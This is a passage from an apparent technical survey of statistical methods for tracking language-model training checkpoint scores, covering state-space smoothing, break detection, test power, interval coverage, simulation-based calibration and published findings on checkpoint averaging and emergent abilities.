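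Splitting the series at known breaks would also work for training runs, for example where developers switch the data mixture. Raising Q for that one step in a state-space model has a similar effect but still lets some information pass across the break. Neither approach finds a break at an unknown checkpoint.

### Disturbances and break terms

A smoothed trend hides a jump, but the smoother's output still contains evidence of it. The smoothed state disturbance is the estimated movement at one step, and the smoothed observation disturbance is the distance between a score and the trend:

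ŵ_t = m_(t|T) − m_(t−1|T)

ê_t = y_t − m_(t|T)

To judge whether ŵ_t or ê_t is unusual, the analyst divides it by its standard deviation. The variance of ŵ_t is Q minus the variance of the step given all the scores. In the example, this is 0.0025 − 0.0019 = 0.0006, so the standard deviation is 0.025. The variance of ê_t is R − P_(t|T) = 0.0076, so its standard deviation is 0.087. The jump of 0.2 produces a smoothed step of 0.049, or 2.0 standard deviations.

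The two disturbances together distinguish a bad score from a lasting shift. The table gives their standardised values at the affected checkpoint when a score error or lasting shift of 0.3 log-odds occurs in the middle of a long run.

| Event | Observation disturbance | State disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| One score 0.3 too high | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Capability rises by 0.3 and stays | 1.3 | 3.0 |

After the single bad score, the next state disturbance is −1.2, because the trend comes back down.

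A more formal method adds a break term to the state equation,

x_t = x_(t−1) + w_t + δ × (1 if t = τ, otherwise 0)

and fits the model with δ free and with δ = 0. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. For a checkpoint chosen in advance, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the linear model with known Q and R, the statistic equals the square of the standardised state disturbance, so the shift of 0.3 gives 8.7. An outlier term in the observation equation gives the square of the other disturbance, which is 1.7. If the event was a single bad score, the two values are 1.3 and 6.8, and the outlier term fits better.

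This comparison can separate an outlier from a shift only if there are later scores. When the event is at the last checkpoint, both terms change the same forecast, and each gives a statistic of 5.5. After one more score, a true shift gives 7.5 for the shift term and 2.8 for the outlier term. A developer who can't wait for another checkpoint could score the last one again on new questions. That would reveal a grading failure or an unlucky draw of questions, but not a temporary change in the weights.

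Estimating Q from the same run weakens the test. A single jump of 0.2 adds 0.04/19 = 0.0021 to the average squared step, which makes the estimate nearly double the true Q of 0.0025. The jump can then look like ordinary movement under the model without a break. Estimating Q from earlier runs avoids this.

### Heavy-tailed steps and penalised outliers

Aravkin and colleagues allow for rare jumps in the state equation by replacing the normally distributed process noise with noise from a Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a step that exceeds 0.15 has less than one chance in a million of also exceeding 0.30. Under a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, the chance that a step exceeding a given size also exceeds twice that size approaches one half as the size grows.

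In their method, a step of size w costs

(r/2) log(1 + w²/(rQ))

where r is the number of degrees of freedom. With r = 4, one step of 0.2 costs 3.2 and four steps of 0.05 cost 1.8. The extra cost of a sudden jump falls from 6 units to 1.4, so the scores have more say in where the jump occurs. The algorithm repeats an ordinary smoothing pass, and in each round it gives the step a process variance of Q + w²/r, using w from the round before. Steps that look large therefore get more freedom in the next round.

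They tested the heavy-tailed smoother on 200 simulated series of 20 measurements, the same length as the running example. It did about as well as the normal smoother when the true curve was a smooth wave. When the curve jumped in the middle, the heavy-tailed smoother followed it closely, while the normal one followed it poorly.

How much this helps depends on the size of the jump. In the running example, with r = 4 and scores without noise, a jump of 0.5 produces a smoothed step of about 0.43, compared with 0.12 under normal noise. A jump of 0.2 produces a step of only about 0.06, barely more than the 0.049 under normal noise. A jump of two standard errors of a single score is too small to trigger the extra freedom. The method also returns a single best path, which may depend on where the algorithm starts because the objective can have several local optima.

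A smoother with heavy tails only in the state equation will treat an extreme enough bad score as two jumps, up and back down. With heavy tails only in the observation equation, it smooths over real jumps instead. In another simulation by Aravkin and colleagues, a smoother of this second kind ignored the outliers but overestimated the curve before a jump and underestimated it after. Giving both equations heavy tails didn't solve the problem, because the smoother treated some good measurements along the jump as possible outliers. It succeeded when they specified which of two sensors was reliable and one of that sensor's rare measurements happened to fall in the middle of the jump. The equivalent for a training run would be to score every fifth checkpoint on a much larger benchmark with checked grading.

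Shankar, Wilms and colleagues (*Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation*, 2025) describe a method that could be used to detect outliers in the scores. It gives each observation its own possible shift γ_t and adds a fixed penalty for each nonzero shift. The algorithm fits the model, flags observations whose forecast errors exceed a threshold λ, treats those as missing, and repeats until the flags stop changing. They tested it on simulated two-dimensional positions with a measurement error of 0.63 per coordinate, after moving 10% of the points. The method found roughly 90% or more of the points moved by 5 units. In series of 1,000 points that mixed outliers of different sizes, it found about 40% of those moved by 3 units.

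This method is hard to use with only twenty checkpoints. Shankar and colleagues observed that it flags too many points in shorter series, and their shortest series had 100 points. Whether the method flags a score also depends on the score's units, because the rule adds the logarithm of the forecast variance to the squared standardised error before comparing the total with λ². For a score three forecast standard deviations from its prediction, the square root of that total is 2.2 if scores are measured in log-odds and 3.4 if they are measured in percentage points, so with λ = 3 the method would flag the score only in percentage points.

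The model has no term for a jump in the state, which Shankar and colleagues leave to future work. They describe a related failure in filters that reject surprising observations as they arrive. Because a rejected observation doesn't update the estimate, the next one looks surprising too, and the filter rejects a series of good observations. A real shift in capability would cause this. If capability rises by 0.5 in the running example and the filter rejects scores more than 2.58 standard deviations from their forecast, it rejects nine scores in a row before its growing uncertainty lets it accept one. Shankar and colleagues propose doubling the variance after each rejection, which reduces the number of rejected scores from nine to two. In a finished run, several flagged scores in a row on the same side of the trend suggest a level shift.

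### The power to detect a shift

The power of a test is the probability that it reports a change that did happen. Consider a shift of 0.2 log-odds at a checkpoint chosen in advance, with five scores on each side and binomial noise only. The estimated shift is the difference between the two averages, and its standard error is

√(R/5 + R/5)

which for R = 0.01 is 0.063. The shift is 3.2 times as large, and a test at the 5% level has 89% power. Closer to the ceiling, the same shift is much harder to detect.

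| Score before | Score after | Shift / standard error | Power | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 3.2 | 89% | 310 |
| 80% | 83.0% | 2.5 | 72% | 490 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 1.4 | 28% | 1,650 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.6 | 10% | 7,900 |

When all checkpoints answer the same questions, the binomial formula overstates the error in the difference between two scores, because most of the question-sampling error cancels. With the fresh error of 0.06 per score from the half-easy, half-hard benchmark, the ratio at 50% would be 5.3. Other assumptions in the calculation are too optimistic. Each row of the next table adds one complication to the case of a 50% score with binomial noise.

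| What the analyst allows for | Standard error of shift | Ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial noise only | 0.063 | 3.2 | 89% |
| Also training wobble | 0.093 | 2.1 | 57% |
| Also a random walk in capability | 0.102 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Also a steady slope of unknown size | 0.128 | 1.6 | 34% |

The wobble in the second row has a standard deviation of 0.08 log-odds, or two points, and half of it carries over from one checkpoint to the next. If it were independent between checkpoints, the difference between the five-score averages on each side would have 0.40 times the wobble's variance. Because of the carryover, the factor is 0.74. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the ratio would be 2.9.

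Ignoring wobble also causes false alarms. An analyst who uses a standard error of 0.063 when the actual one is 0.093 will report a shift in 18% of runs where none occurred, instead of 5%.

The test in the third row checks whether the jump is larger than capability's usual movement. The last few scores before the jump, the first few after it, and one step of process noise set a minimum for the test's standard error. In the example, an unlimited number of scores on each side would reduce the standard error only from 0.1023 to 0.1015.

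The fourth row shows that a shift is harder to detect when it has to be separated from drift, because a step and a slope look similar over ten checkpoints. Using all 20 checkpoints, with the step in the middle, raises the ratio to 2.2, but only if the slope was constant for the whole run. Slope changes are similarly hard to detect. With straight lines on either side of the midpoint and binomial noise only, the standard error of the change in slope is 0.016 log-odds per checkpoint. If a run gaining 0.05 per checkpoint slowed to 0.02 halfway through, the test would detect the change about half the time.

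### Searching for the break and looking repeatedly

The 5% level applies to a single test at a checkpoint chosen before seeing the scores. Analysts often look at the curve first and then test where it seems to jump. The highest and lowest of 20 independent scores differ by 3.7 standard errors on average, so a model that stays at 50% will typically have two checkpoints with scores about nine points apart.

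Searching systematically has the same problem. An analyst might split the run after each checkpoint from 5 to 15, each time comparing the average of all scores before the split with the average of all scores after it. If capability is constant and the noise is independent, at least one of the 11 tests exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors in about 20% of runs. This rate is lower than 11 independent tests would give because neighbouring splits use nearly the same averages. Raising the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors brings the false-positive rate back to 5%.

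Dividing 5% by the number of tests is a simpler correction that is safe however the tests are correlated. For 11 tests, the threshold is 2.84. Applying this correction to the comparison of five scores on each side reduces the power to detect the shift of 0.2 from 89% to 63% at a score of 50%, and from 28% to 7% at 95%.

Testing repeatedly during the run also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer knows a model's score before fine-tuning precisely, and tests after every checkpoint whether the average score since then differs from it. If fine-tuning has no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 5% after one checkpoint, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Raising the threshold for the z-statistic from 1.96 to 2.67 at every checkpoint keeps the chance at 5% over all 20 tests. The same problem arises when analysts test for a faster trend across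 model releases and repeat the test as each new model appears.

*Analysis and design of behavioral experiments to characterize population learning* (Smith, Stefani and colleagues, 2005) estimates the learning curves of a group and its members in one state-space model, which allows comparisons within and between groups without many separate hypothesis tests. For training, the group could be several runs of one recipe. The joint model handles the correlations between the comparisons, but an analyst who searches its output for the most striking difference still needs a threshold that accounts for the search.

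Simulation can provide that threshold for almost any procedure:

1. State what "no change" means. For a claim that capability rose at all, it is constant capability. For a claim about a jump, it is a steady slope, a random walk, or both.
2. Simulate 20 scores under that assumption, with the same number of questions and realistic wobble.
3. Apply the entire procedure, including the estimation of Q, the search over checkpoints and every interim look, and record the largest test statistic.
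4. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the value that only 5% of the simulated runs exceed.

With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation error in the false alarm rate is about 0.2 percentage points. Errors in the assumed noise matter much more, as the 18% rate from ignoring wobble shows. Repeating the simulation for several plausible sizes and durations of wobble, and keeping the highest threshold, helps guard against this. Adding a shift to the simulated runs then gives the power of the complete procedure.

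### Delay and hindsight

During a run, a developer has to wait for enough evidence to detect a change. If ten scores precede a shift of 0.2 and the only noise is binomial, the expected ratio of the shift to its standard error is 1.9 after one new score, 2.6 after two and 3.0 after three. This ratio passes the single-test threshold at the second new checkpoint and the threshold for 20 looks at the third. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

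When capability climbs steadily, the filter's lag adds to the delay in detecting a change. In the climb from 38% to 62%, the smoother's probability that capability had passed 50% reached 95% at checkpoint 13. The filter's probability reached 95% only at checkpoint 15, because its estimate runs 0.078 below the truth and has a wider band.

*Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* uses the term "ideal observer" for an estimate made after seeing every trial. Such an estimate uses later data, so nobody could have acted on it at the time. If a report uses a smoother to estimate that a model passed some level at checkpoint 13, the developers may not have been able to know it until several checkpoints later. The smoothed trend can also appear to show an early warning that never existed. In the jump example, it begins to rise at checkpoint 8 or earlier,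 although capability and the expected scores were flat until checkpoint 11.

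## Do the uncertainty intervals cover the truth as often as they claim?

A set of 95% intervals around a smoothed trend can deserve its label in different senses:

- **Prior-average coverage:** if the model's own equations generate many trends and their scores, 95% of the intervals contain the true capability.
- **Curve-average coverage:** for one fixed true curve, the coverage of the individual intervals, averaged over the checkpoints, is 95%.
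- **Honesty:** for every true curve in a stated class, each interval contains the true capability with a probability of at least 95%.

When its model is right, an exact smoother has correct prior-average coverage, meaning that its 95% intervals contain the true capability 95% of the time on average across curves drawn from the prior. This is because, given the scores, the true capability is a draw from the smoothing distribution, and the interval contains 95% of that distribution. Rousseau (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, writes out this average, which allows coverage to be too high for some curves and too low for others.

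In the running example, the smoothed estimate has an error variance of 0.0024 in the middle of the run, of which 0.0013 comes from noise in the scores. The other 0.0011 comes from real movement that the smoother flattens, averaged over all random walks. For any particular curve, this flattening causes a fixed bias, which is zero if the curve is flat and large next to a jump.

The table gives coverage for a curve that is flat except for one jump between checkpoints 10 and 11, with independent binomial noise.

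| Jump, log-odds | Score before and after | Coverage at the two checkpoints beside the jump | Average coverage over 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 50%, 52.5% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 50%, 55.0% | 72% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50%, 57.4% | 32% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 62.2% | under 1% | 79% |

With a jump of 0.2, curve-average coverage equals the nominal level, but coverage is poor at the two checkpoints on either side of the jump. The smoother's estimate tends to be too high just before the jump and too low just after it, and in about 56% of runs the band misses the truth at one or both of these checkpoints. This barely affects prior-average coverage, because the random walk gives a step this large a probability of about one in 16,000.

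Low and Ma (2015), in another discussion of the same paper, found a similar pattern in simulations. The true curve was flat with one narrow peak, and the smoothness of the bands was estimated from the data. With 1,024 noisy observations, the band contained the whole curve in 55% of 500 simulations, but it missed at most 3.3% of the curve in 95% of them. With 8,192 observations, the band was narrower and contained the whole curve less than 40% of the time.

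### What honesty costs

An analyst who wants to date a jump needs coverage at the jump itself, which honest intervals guarantee. *On nonparametric confidence intervals* (Low, 1997) proves that, for the usual classes of smooth curves, honest intervals cannot also be short when the true curve is smooth and widen only when it is not.

The argument compares two curves that predict almost the same scores, such as a flat curve and the same curve with a small bump at checkpoint 10. No procedure can reliably tell them apart. An interval that covers the top of the bump when the bump exists must therefore usually include that height when the curve is flat. Low's inequality for an interval with coverage 1 − α is

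expected length ≥ (1 − α − ε/4) × ω(ε)

where ω(ε) is the largest difference, at the point of interest, between the true curve and any other curve in the class whose data distribution is within a distance ε. The bound doesn't depend on having a large sample. Low worked it out for estimating a probability density, and notes that a similar analysis applies to curves observed with noise.

The next table shows the result of this reasoning for the middle of the running example, using the most powerful test between each pair of curves. Each class contains all curves that change by at most a given amount per checkpoint. For comparison, the random-walk smoother's interval is ±0.097, and the interval from a single score is ±0.196.

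| Largest step in the class | Lower limit on an honest interval's average half-width when the true curve is flat | Worst coverage of the smoother's ±0.097 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.089 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.118 | 49% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 0% |
| no limit | 0.167 | 0% |

The smoother does worst when capability rises at the maximum rate to a peak at the checkpoint being estimated, then falls at the same rate. If capability never moves by more than 0.02 per checkpoint, the smoother's intervals cover the truth almost as often as they should. If steps of 0.2 are possible, intervals must average at least ±0.161 to reach their stated coverage, even when all the scores suggest a flat curve, and most of the benefit of smoothing is lost.

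Only an assumption about the curve can make honest intervals shorter. As Low points out, an estimate can adapt to the curve's smoothness even when the length of an honest interval cannot. *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) later derived sharp bounds on that length and constructed intervals within a constant factor of them.

Low also describes an exception for curves that can only rise. The bump is then impossible, and Hengartner and Stark had already constructed intervals that adapt under this assumption. Models can lose abilities during training, especially when developers change the data, so an analyst who rules out declines in a learning curve should have a reason to do so.

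### When the data choose the smoothness

In practice, analysts often estimate the process noise from the same scores, hoping that the intervals will adapt. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, studied when this works. They describe a curve by an infinite list of coefficients θ_1, θ_2 and so on, which can be thought of as the sizes of faster and faster waves. The data give each coefficient with some noise. The prior for θ_i is normal with mean 0 and variance

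i^(−1−2α)

so a larger α means a smoother curve. They choose α by maximum likelihood, then take a ball around the estimated curve that contains 95% of the posterior probability. They also allow the ball's radius to be multiplied by a constant L.

They also show that this procedure fails for some curves. These curves meet an ordinary smoothness condition, but their coefficients include long runs of zeros. At any noise level, only the slower waves can be detected in the data. If the coefficients of those waves end in a long run of zeros, the procedure overestimates the curve's smoothness and makes the ball too small. Coverage tends to zero along a sequence of ever lower noise levels. In a simulation with one such curve, the estimate at some noise levels was far from the truth while the credible set was very narrow.

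The positive result requires a "polished tail":

Σ_(i≥N) θ_i² ≤ L₀ × Σ_(i=N to ρN) θ_i², for every N ≥ N₀

where L₀, N₀ and ρ are constants. The condition says that the total size of all waves from N onwards can't be much larger than that of the next block of waves. What the data can't show must therefore resemble what they can. For all such curves together, some fixed L makes the coverage tend to 1, and the ball still has nearly the best possible size. The sets are therefore conservative rather than exact, and an analyst gets no practical value for L from the theorem.

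Szabó and colleagues argue that the exceptions are rare, since almost every curve drawn from one of their priors has a polished tail from some point on. That will only persuade someone who already trusts the prior. They also note that excluding the exceptions hardly makes estimation easier.

The discussants mostly accepted the results but differed on what to conclude. Nickl (2014) stressed that every method, Bayesian or not, needs some such condition to adapt. Rousseau pointed out that the same curve can have a polished tail when broken into one set of waves but not when broken into another. She still preferred to be "slightly dishonest" by starting with intervals of the best size and then finding out for which curves they are honest.

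*Rejoinder to discussions* (Szabó et al., 2015) shows that averaging over α succeeds and fails in the same way as estimating it. It also covers a version closer to estimating Q, in which α is fixed and the data determine an overall scale. Coverage again holds for true curves with polished tails, but the sets can be unnecessarily large when the true curve is much smoother than the prior.

These theorems describe what happens as the noise shrinks to zero. We can't tell from 20 scores whether an infinite list of coefficients has a polished tail, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the running example. The procedure can still fail there in the same way. Suppose capability is flat for 19 checkpoints and jumps by 0.2 at the last. In roughly half of such runs, the likelihood is highest near Q = 0, because one high score is weak evidence against 19 flat ones. The smoother then averages all 20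 scores, and its interval for the last checkpoint, about 0.01 ± 0.044, almost never covers the true value of 0.2.

With Q fixed at 0.0025, the interval at the last checkpoint would cover the truth about half the time. Szabó and colleagues mention the more cautious option of using a prior rougher than the true curve. With Q = 0.04, coverage at the last checkpoint rises to 95%, but the interval is ±0.18, only slightly narrower than the ±0.196 from that checkpoint's score alone.

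### Simulation-based calibration

Approximate smoothers can lose even prior-average coverage, either because the approximation is poor or because the code has a bug. Simulation-based calibration tests for this. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the general procedure. For the running example, the steps are:

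1. Draw a true trend from the prior. For example, draw capability at checkpoint 1 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then add 19 random steps with variance Q. If the smoother also estimates Q, draw Q from its prior first.
2. Simulate the number of correct answers out of 400 at each checkpoint.
3. Run the smoother on these counts, using the same prior, and draw 99 whole paths from its approximate posterior.
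4. Choose a quantity, such as capability at checkpoint 20 or the gain from checkpoint 10 to 15. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 2,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is right, the true value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Each of the 100 ranks should then occur about 20 times, and between 10 and 32 times in 99% of cases.

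The shape of the histogram helps identify an error. If the intervals are too narrow, the true value often falls above or below nearly all the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the smoother's estimates are too low, high ranks are too common. The draws should be independent, because correlated draws cause spikes at both ends that can be mistaken for a sign of narrow intervals.

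The test averages over the prior, so it can miss rare failures. For example, the extended filter can be badly wrong at the start of a run that scores near 100%. With the prior in step 1, only about 3 of the 2,000 simulated runs would start above a capability of 3, which corresponds to a score of 95%. To test a smoother for an easy benchmark, the analyst should choose a prior that puts most runs near 100%.

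Ranking only the parameters can also miss a bug that makes the smoother ignore the scores and return draws from the prior. The true trend is itself a draw from the prior, so its ranks are uniform and the smoother passes. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. They especially recommend the joint likelihood, which here is the probability of all 20 counts given a path. The true path usually fits its own scores better than paths drawn from the prior do, so the bug would produce too many high ranks. With suitable quantities of this kind, the test can in principle detect any error in the posterior.

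*Learning Nonlinear Dynamics* (Failenschmid, Vogelsmeier and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to a sampler for state-space models that learn an unknown state equation from data. The sampler converged reliably across many simulated series, and its posteriors were well calibrated.

A uniform histogram doesn't show that the model describes real training runs. Talts and colleagues explicitly limit the test to the computation, and Modrák and colleagues say it can't detect a mismatch between the model and the process behind the real data. A smoother that ignores training wobble would therefore pass.

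### Widening intervals that are too narrow

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the same simulations to correct intervals. In each simulated run, they divide the error of the estimate by its reported standard deviation:

z = (true value − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation

If the posteriors are right, z has a standard deviation of 1 across the simulations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the first method makes every interval 1.5 times as wide. A second method searches for the factor that gives the intervals the right coverage at one chosen level, such as 95%.

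The first test used a correct posterior that had been made three times too narrow, and the z method gave a widening factor of 3.08. The second applied a fast variational approximation to a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools. The factors were between 2.4 and 2.6, although about two would have been enough to match the width of an accurate posterior. The intervals needed the extra width because the approximate posteriors were also centred in the wrong place, by amounts that varied between simulations.

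A single factor restores coverage on average, so it makes intervals too wide in runs where the approximation was already good. It also applies to only one quantity, so an analyst would need separate factors for the final capability and for the gain between two checkpoints.

Simulated trends can be drawn from the real run's posterior instead of the prior, so that they resemble that run. Cai and colleagues show that this can make a correct posterior wrong. In a simple example with exact computation, the correct posterior had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The procedure changed these to 0.75 and 0.61, so the estimate moved away from the right value and became overconfident.

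The same calculation can measure how much a wrong model affects coverage, if the analyst simulates from a more realistic one. For example, if wobble doubles the fresh noise and the filter doesn't allow for it, the z-scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Widening the intervals by that factor restores average coverage, provided the simulated wobble is as large as the real wobble.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

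Even the interval for a single score can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula, which comes from the central limit theorem:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / N)

The simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with 200 simulated sets of answers for each, on 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers many times, also covered the truth too rarely.

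Two simple alternatives came close to the stated coverage at every size: a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on accuracy, and the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. If a model answers 35 of 36 questions correctly, the usual interval runs from 92% to 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 86% to 99.5%. If the model answers all 36 correctly, the usual interval has zero width.

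The main test favored the Bayesian interval because the simulated accuracies were drawn from its own prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average over that prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. A mismatched prior mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small datasets, and this problem shrank quickly as N grew.

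The standard methods did worse on other designs. When questions came in groups, such as several about one passage, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage for question sets of all sizes. When two models answered the same questions, as two checkpoints do, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between them covered the truth far less often than claimed on small sets.

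Even a benchmark with 400 questions can be small in this sense. At a true accuracy of 99%, we expect only four wrong answers. The usual interval then covers the true accuracy 91% of the time, and the Wilson interval covers it 93% of the time. A state-space model that treats the counts as binomial avoids the normal approximation behind these intervals.

### Checks against real scores

Nobody observes true capability, so an analyst can check coverage on real runs only indirectly.

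Before each new score arrives, the filter gives a 95% interval for it, which extends 1.96 forecast standard deviations either side of the forecast. In the example's steady state, this is ±0.25 log-odds, or about 6 points. A run of 20 checkpoints provides 19 forecasts. If the model is right, four or more scores fall outside their intervals in only 1.3% of runs, so four misses are a reasonable threshold for suspecting the model.

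The alarm is weak for a single run. If wobble doubles the fresh noise, forecast coverage drops to 86%, but only about a quarter of runs have four or more misses. Pooling ten runs makes the problem much easier to detect, because the analyst would see about 26 misses instead of the 9 or 10 the model predicts.

A model can forecast scores well and still give bad intervals for capability. For example, a model with too much process noise and too little observation noise can forecast about as well as one with the correct amounts. Comparing forecasts with the next score also can't reveal question-sampling error, because that error shifts both together.

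To detect question-sampling error, the analyst can split the 400 questions at random, smooth the scores from one half, and compare the result with the scores on the other half. On the half-easy, half-hard benchmark, the gap between the two halves, averaged over 20 checkpoints, has a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with 1.1 points if all errors were independent. A gap that persists through the run is therefore more informative than the number of misses at individual checkpoints.

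A single split gives only one such gap, so the analyst should repeat the split many times. Even then, this check mostly misses wobble, which can raise or lower both halves together. It also misses errors in the prompt or grading script that affect every question.

Developers can estimate wobble by restarting training several times from one checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and scoring each branch soon after. Capability has little time to diverge, so the spread of the scores mostly reflects wobble and decoding noise. If the spread is larger than R implies, the intervals are too narrow. With ten branches, the estimated standard deviation is accurate to within about 24%.

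The branches share the questions, the grader and any random variation already present at the starting checkpoint, so their spread can be too small. Complete training runs with new seeds avoid the common starting point, but their true capabilities may differ.

The analyst can also plant a change of known size in real data. On a four-option benchmark, for example, replacing a random 10% of the answers with random guesses lowers an expected score of 60% to 56.5%, a fall of 0.14 log-odds. Replacing answers this way from some checkpoint onwards creates a lasting drop while keeping the real variation between checkpoints. The analyst repeats this with many starting checkpoints, runs and random replacements, and counts how often the interval for the change contains the planted value.

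The test works best on closely spaced checkpoints late in training, where real capability should barely change. Elsewhere, the total change is the planted change plus an unknown real one. The result applies only to the kind of change that was planted. Random guesses lower performance on all questions the model usually gets right, whereas a real loss may affect a single topic. Coverage may also be good for a sudden drop but poor for a gradual one.

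## What has been found in real series of training checkpoints?

Most published studies of real checkpoint series use plain averages or change-point searches rather than state-space models. Averaging has the best evidence behind it.

### What averaging buys

Developers often choose the training data for a large model by training a small model on each candidate dataset and picking the dataset whose model scores best. Heineman and colleagues used 25 datasets to measure how often such choices are right. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether models with 60 million parameters ranked in the same order as models with one billion. They then repeated the check after averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints. The table gives the results for the average score on 30 benchmarks.

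| Which scores they averaged over checkpoints | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (final checkpoint only) | 68.9% |
| Large models | 69.5% |
| Small models | 70.7% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The full gain is 2.4 percentage points, or about seven more correct decisions among the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. Most of it comes from averaging the small models' scores. The rest comes from averaging the large models' scores, and is harder to interpret because that averaging also changes which order counts as correct.

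Gains on single benchmarks were small and uneven. On HellaSwag, correct decisions rose from 92.4% to 94.0%, while on the programming benchmark HumanEval they stayed at 95.6%. The paper's text mentions two benchmarks that did not improve, but five in its main results table got worse, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains may be small partly because these scores measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which fluctuates much less than accuracy. On Minerva MATH, for example, the signal-to-noise ratio was 1.9 for exact answers and 89 for the probability-based score. Averaging may therefore help more with ordinary accuracy.

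The same averaging also reduced errors on 20 of the 30 benchmarks when Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of smaller ones. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

A third test measured how often a developer comparing two unfinished runs would pick the one that ends up better. Choosing by an exponential moving average of the scores was right more often than choosing by the latest score, at almost every point in training. A moving average lags behind a rising curve, but the lags largely cancel in the comparison when the two models improve at similar rates. With the running example's filter, the lags of a model gaining 0.05 log-odds per checkpoint and one gaining 0.04 would differ by only about 0.4 percentage points.

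### A gain that disappeared

Averaging can also reverse a conclusion. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had argued that this warm-up teaches models something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by comparing models with and without the warm-up on four data mixtures and at three model sizes, 12 comparisons in all. One test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of English grammar. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

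For one 500-million-parameter model, the warm-up raised the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over the last six scored checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and the model scored higher with the warm-up at only two of the six. The five checkpoints before the final one therefore average about −0.9 points. The six-checkpoint average doesn't show that the warm-up does harm, because the six differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the standard error of their mean would be 0.8 points even if they were independent.

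Half of the 12 BLiMP comparisons changed sign in this way. No comparison changed sign when scores were averaged over ten other benchmarks. The final checkpoint's score on those benchmarks differed from the six-checkpoint average by a mean of 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for BLiMP.

BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the binomial standard error of a score near 80% is only about 0.15 points. The differences between checkpoints are roughly ten times larger, which suggests they come from training wobble. If a state-space model's observation noise variance R were set from the binomial formula, its capability estimate would follow nearly all of this movement.

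Yamaguchi and colleagues also continued some runs to 100 billion tokens. On one data mixture, the model with the warm-up was 3.1 points behind on BLiMP after 21 billion tokens, 10.3 behind after 42 billion and 1.2 behind after 63 billion, so most of the 10-point gap was temporary. On another mixture, the model was 0.7 points behind after 84 billion tokens and 15.5 behind after 100 billion. The run ended there, so a smoother would have no later scores to distinguish a passing disturbance from a lasting loss.

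They call a gain stable if its average over the six checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation across them. By this rule, the gain was stable in ten of the 12 comparisons for the other benchmarks and in one of 12 for BLiMP. If the warm-up had no effect and the six differences were independent, a gain would pass about 3% of the time. If neighbouring differences instead had a correlation of 0.5, it would pass roughly 12% of the time. The rule is therefore a sensible screen for random fluctuations, but its false alarm rate depends on how long they last.

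It also gives no information about other training runs. For one model, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds. On a test of how well the model predicts a text that repeats an earlier list of nouns, the warm-up reduced the prediction error by 0.073 with the first seed, which is three times the standard deviation between checkpoints. With the second seed, the error rose by 0.014. The HellaSwag score improved with all three seeds, by 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points.

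### Abrupt gains at random times

Seeds can also determine when a model acquires an ability, or whether it does at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints per run.

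Each test was a single prompt with one correct next word or symbol. The four tasks were:

- finishing the second copy of a string of digits
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

An ability counted as present once the correct continuation was the model's most probable one.

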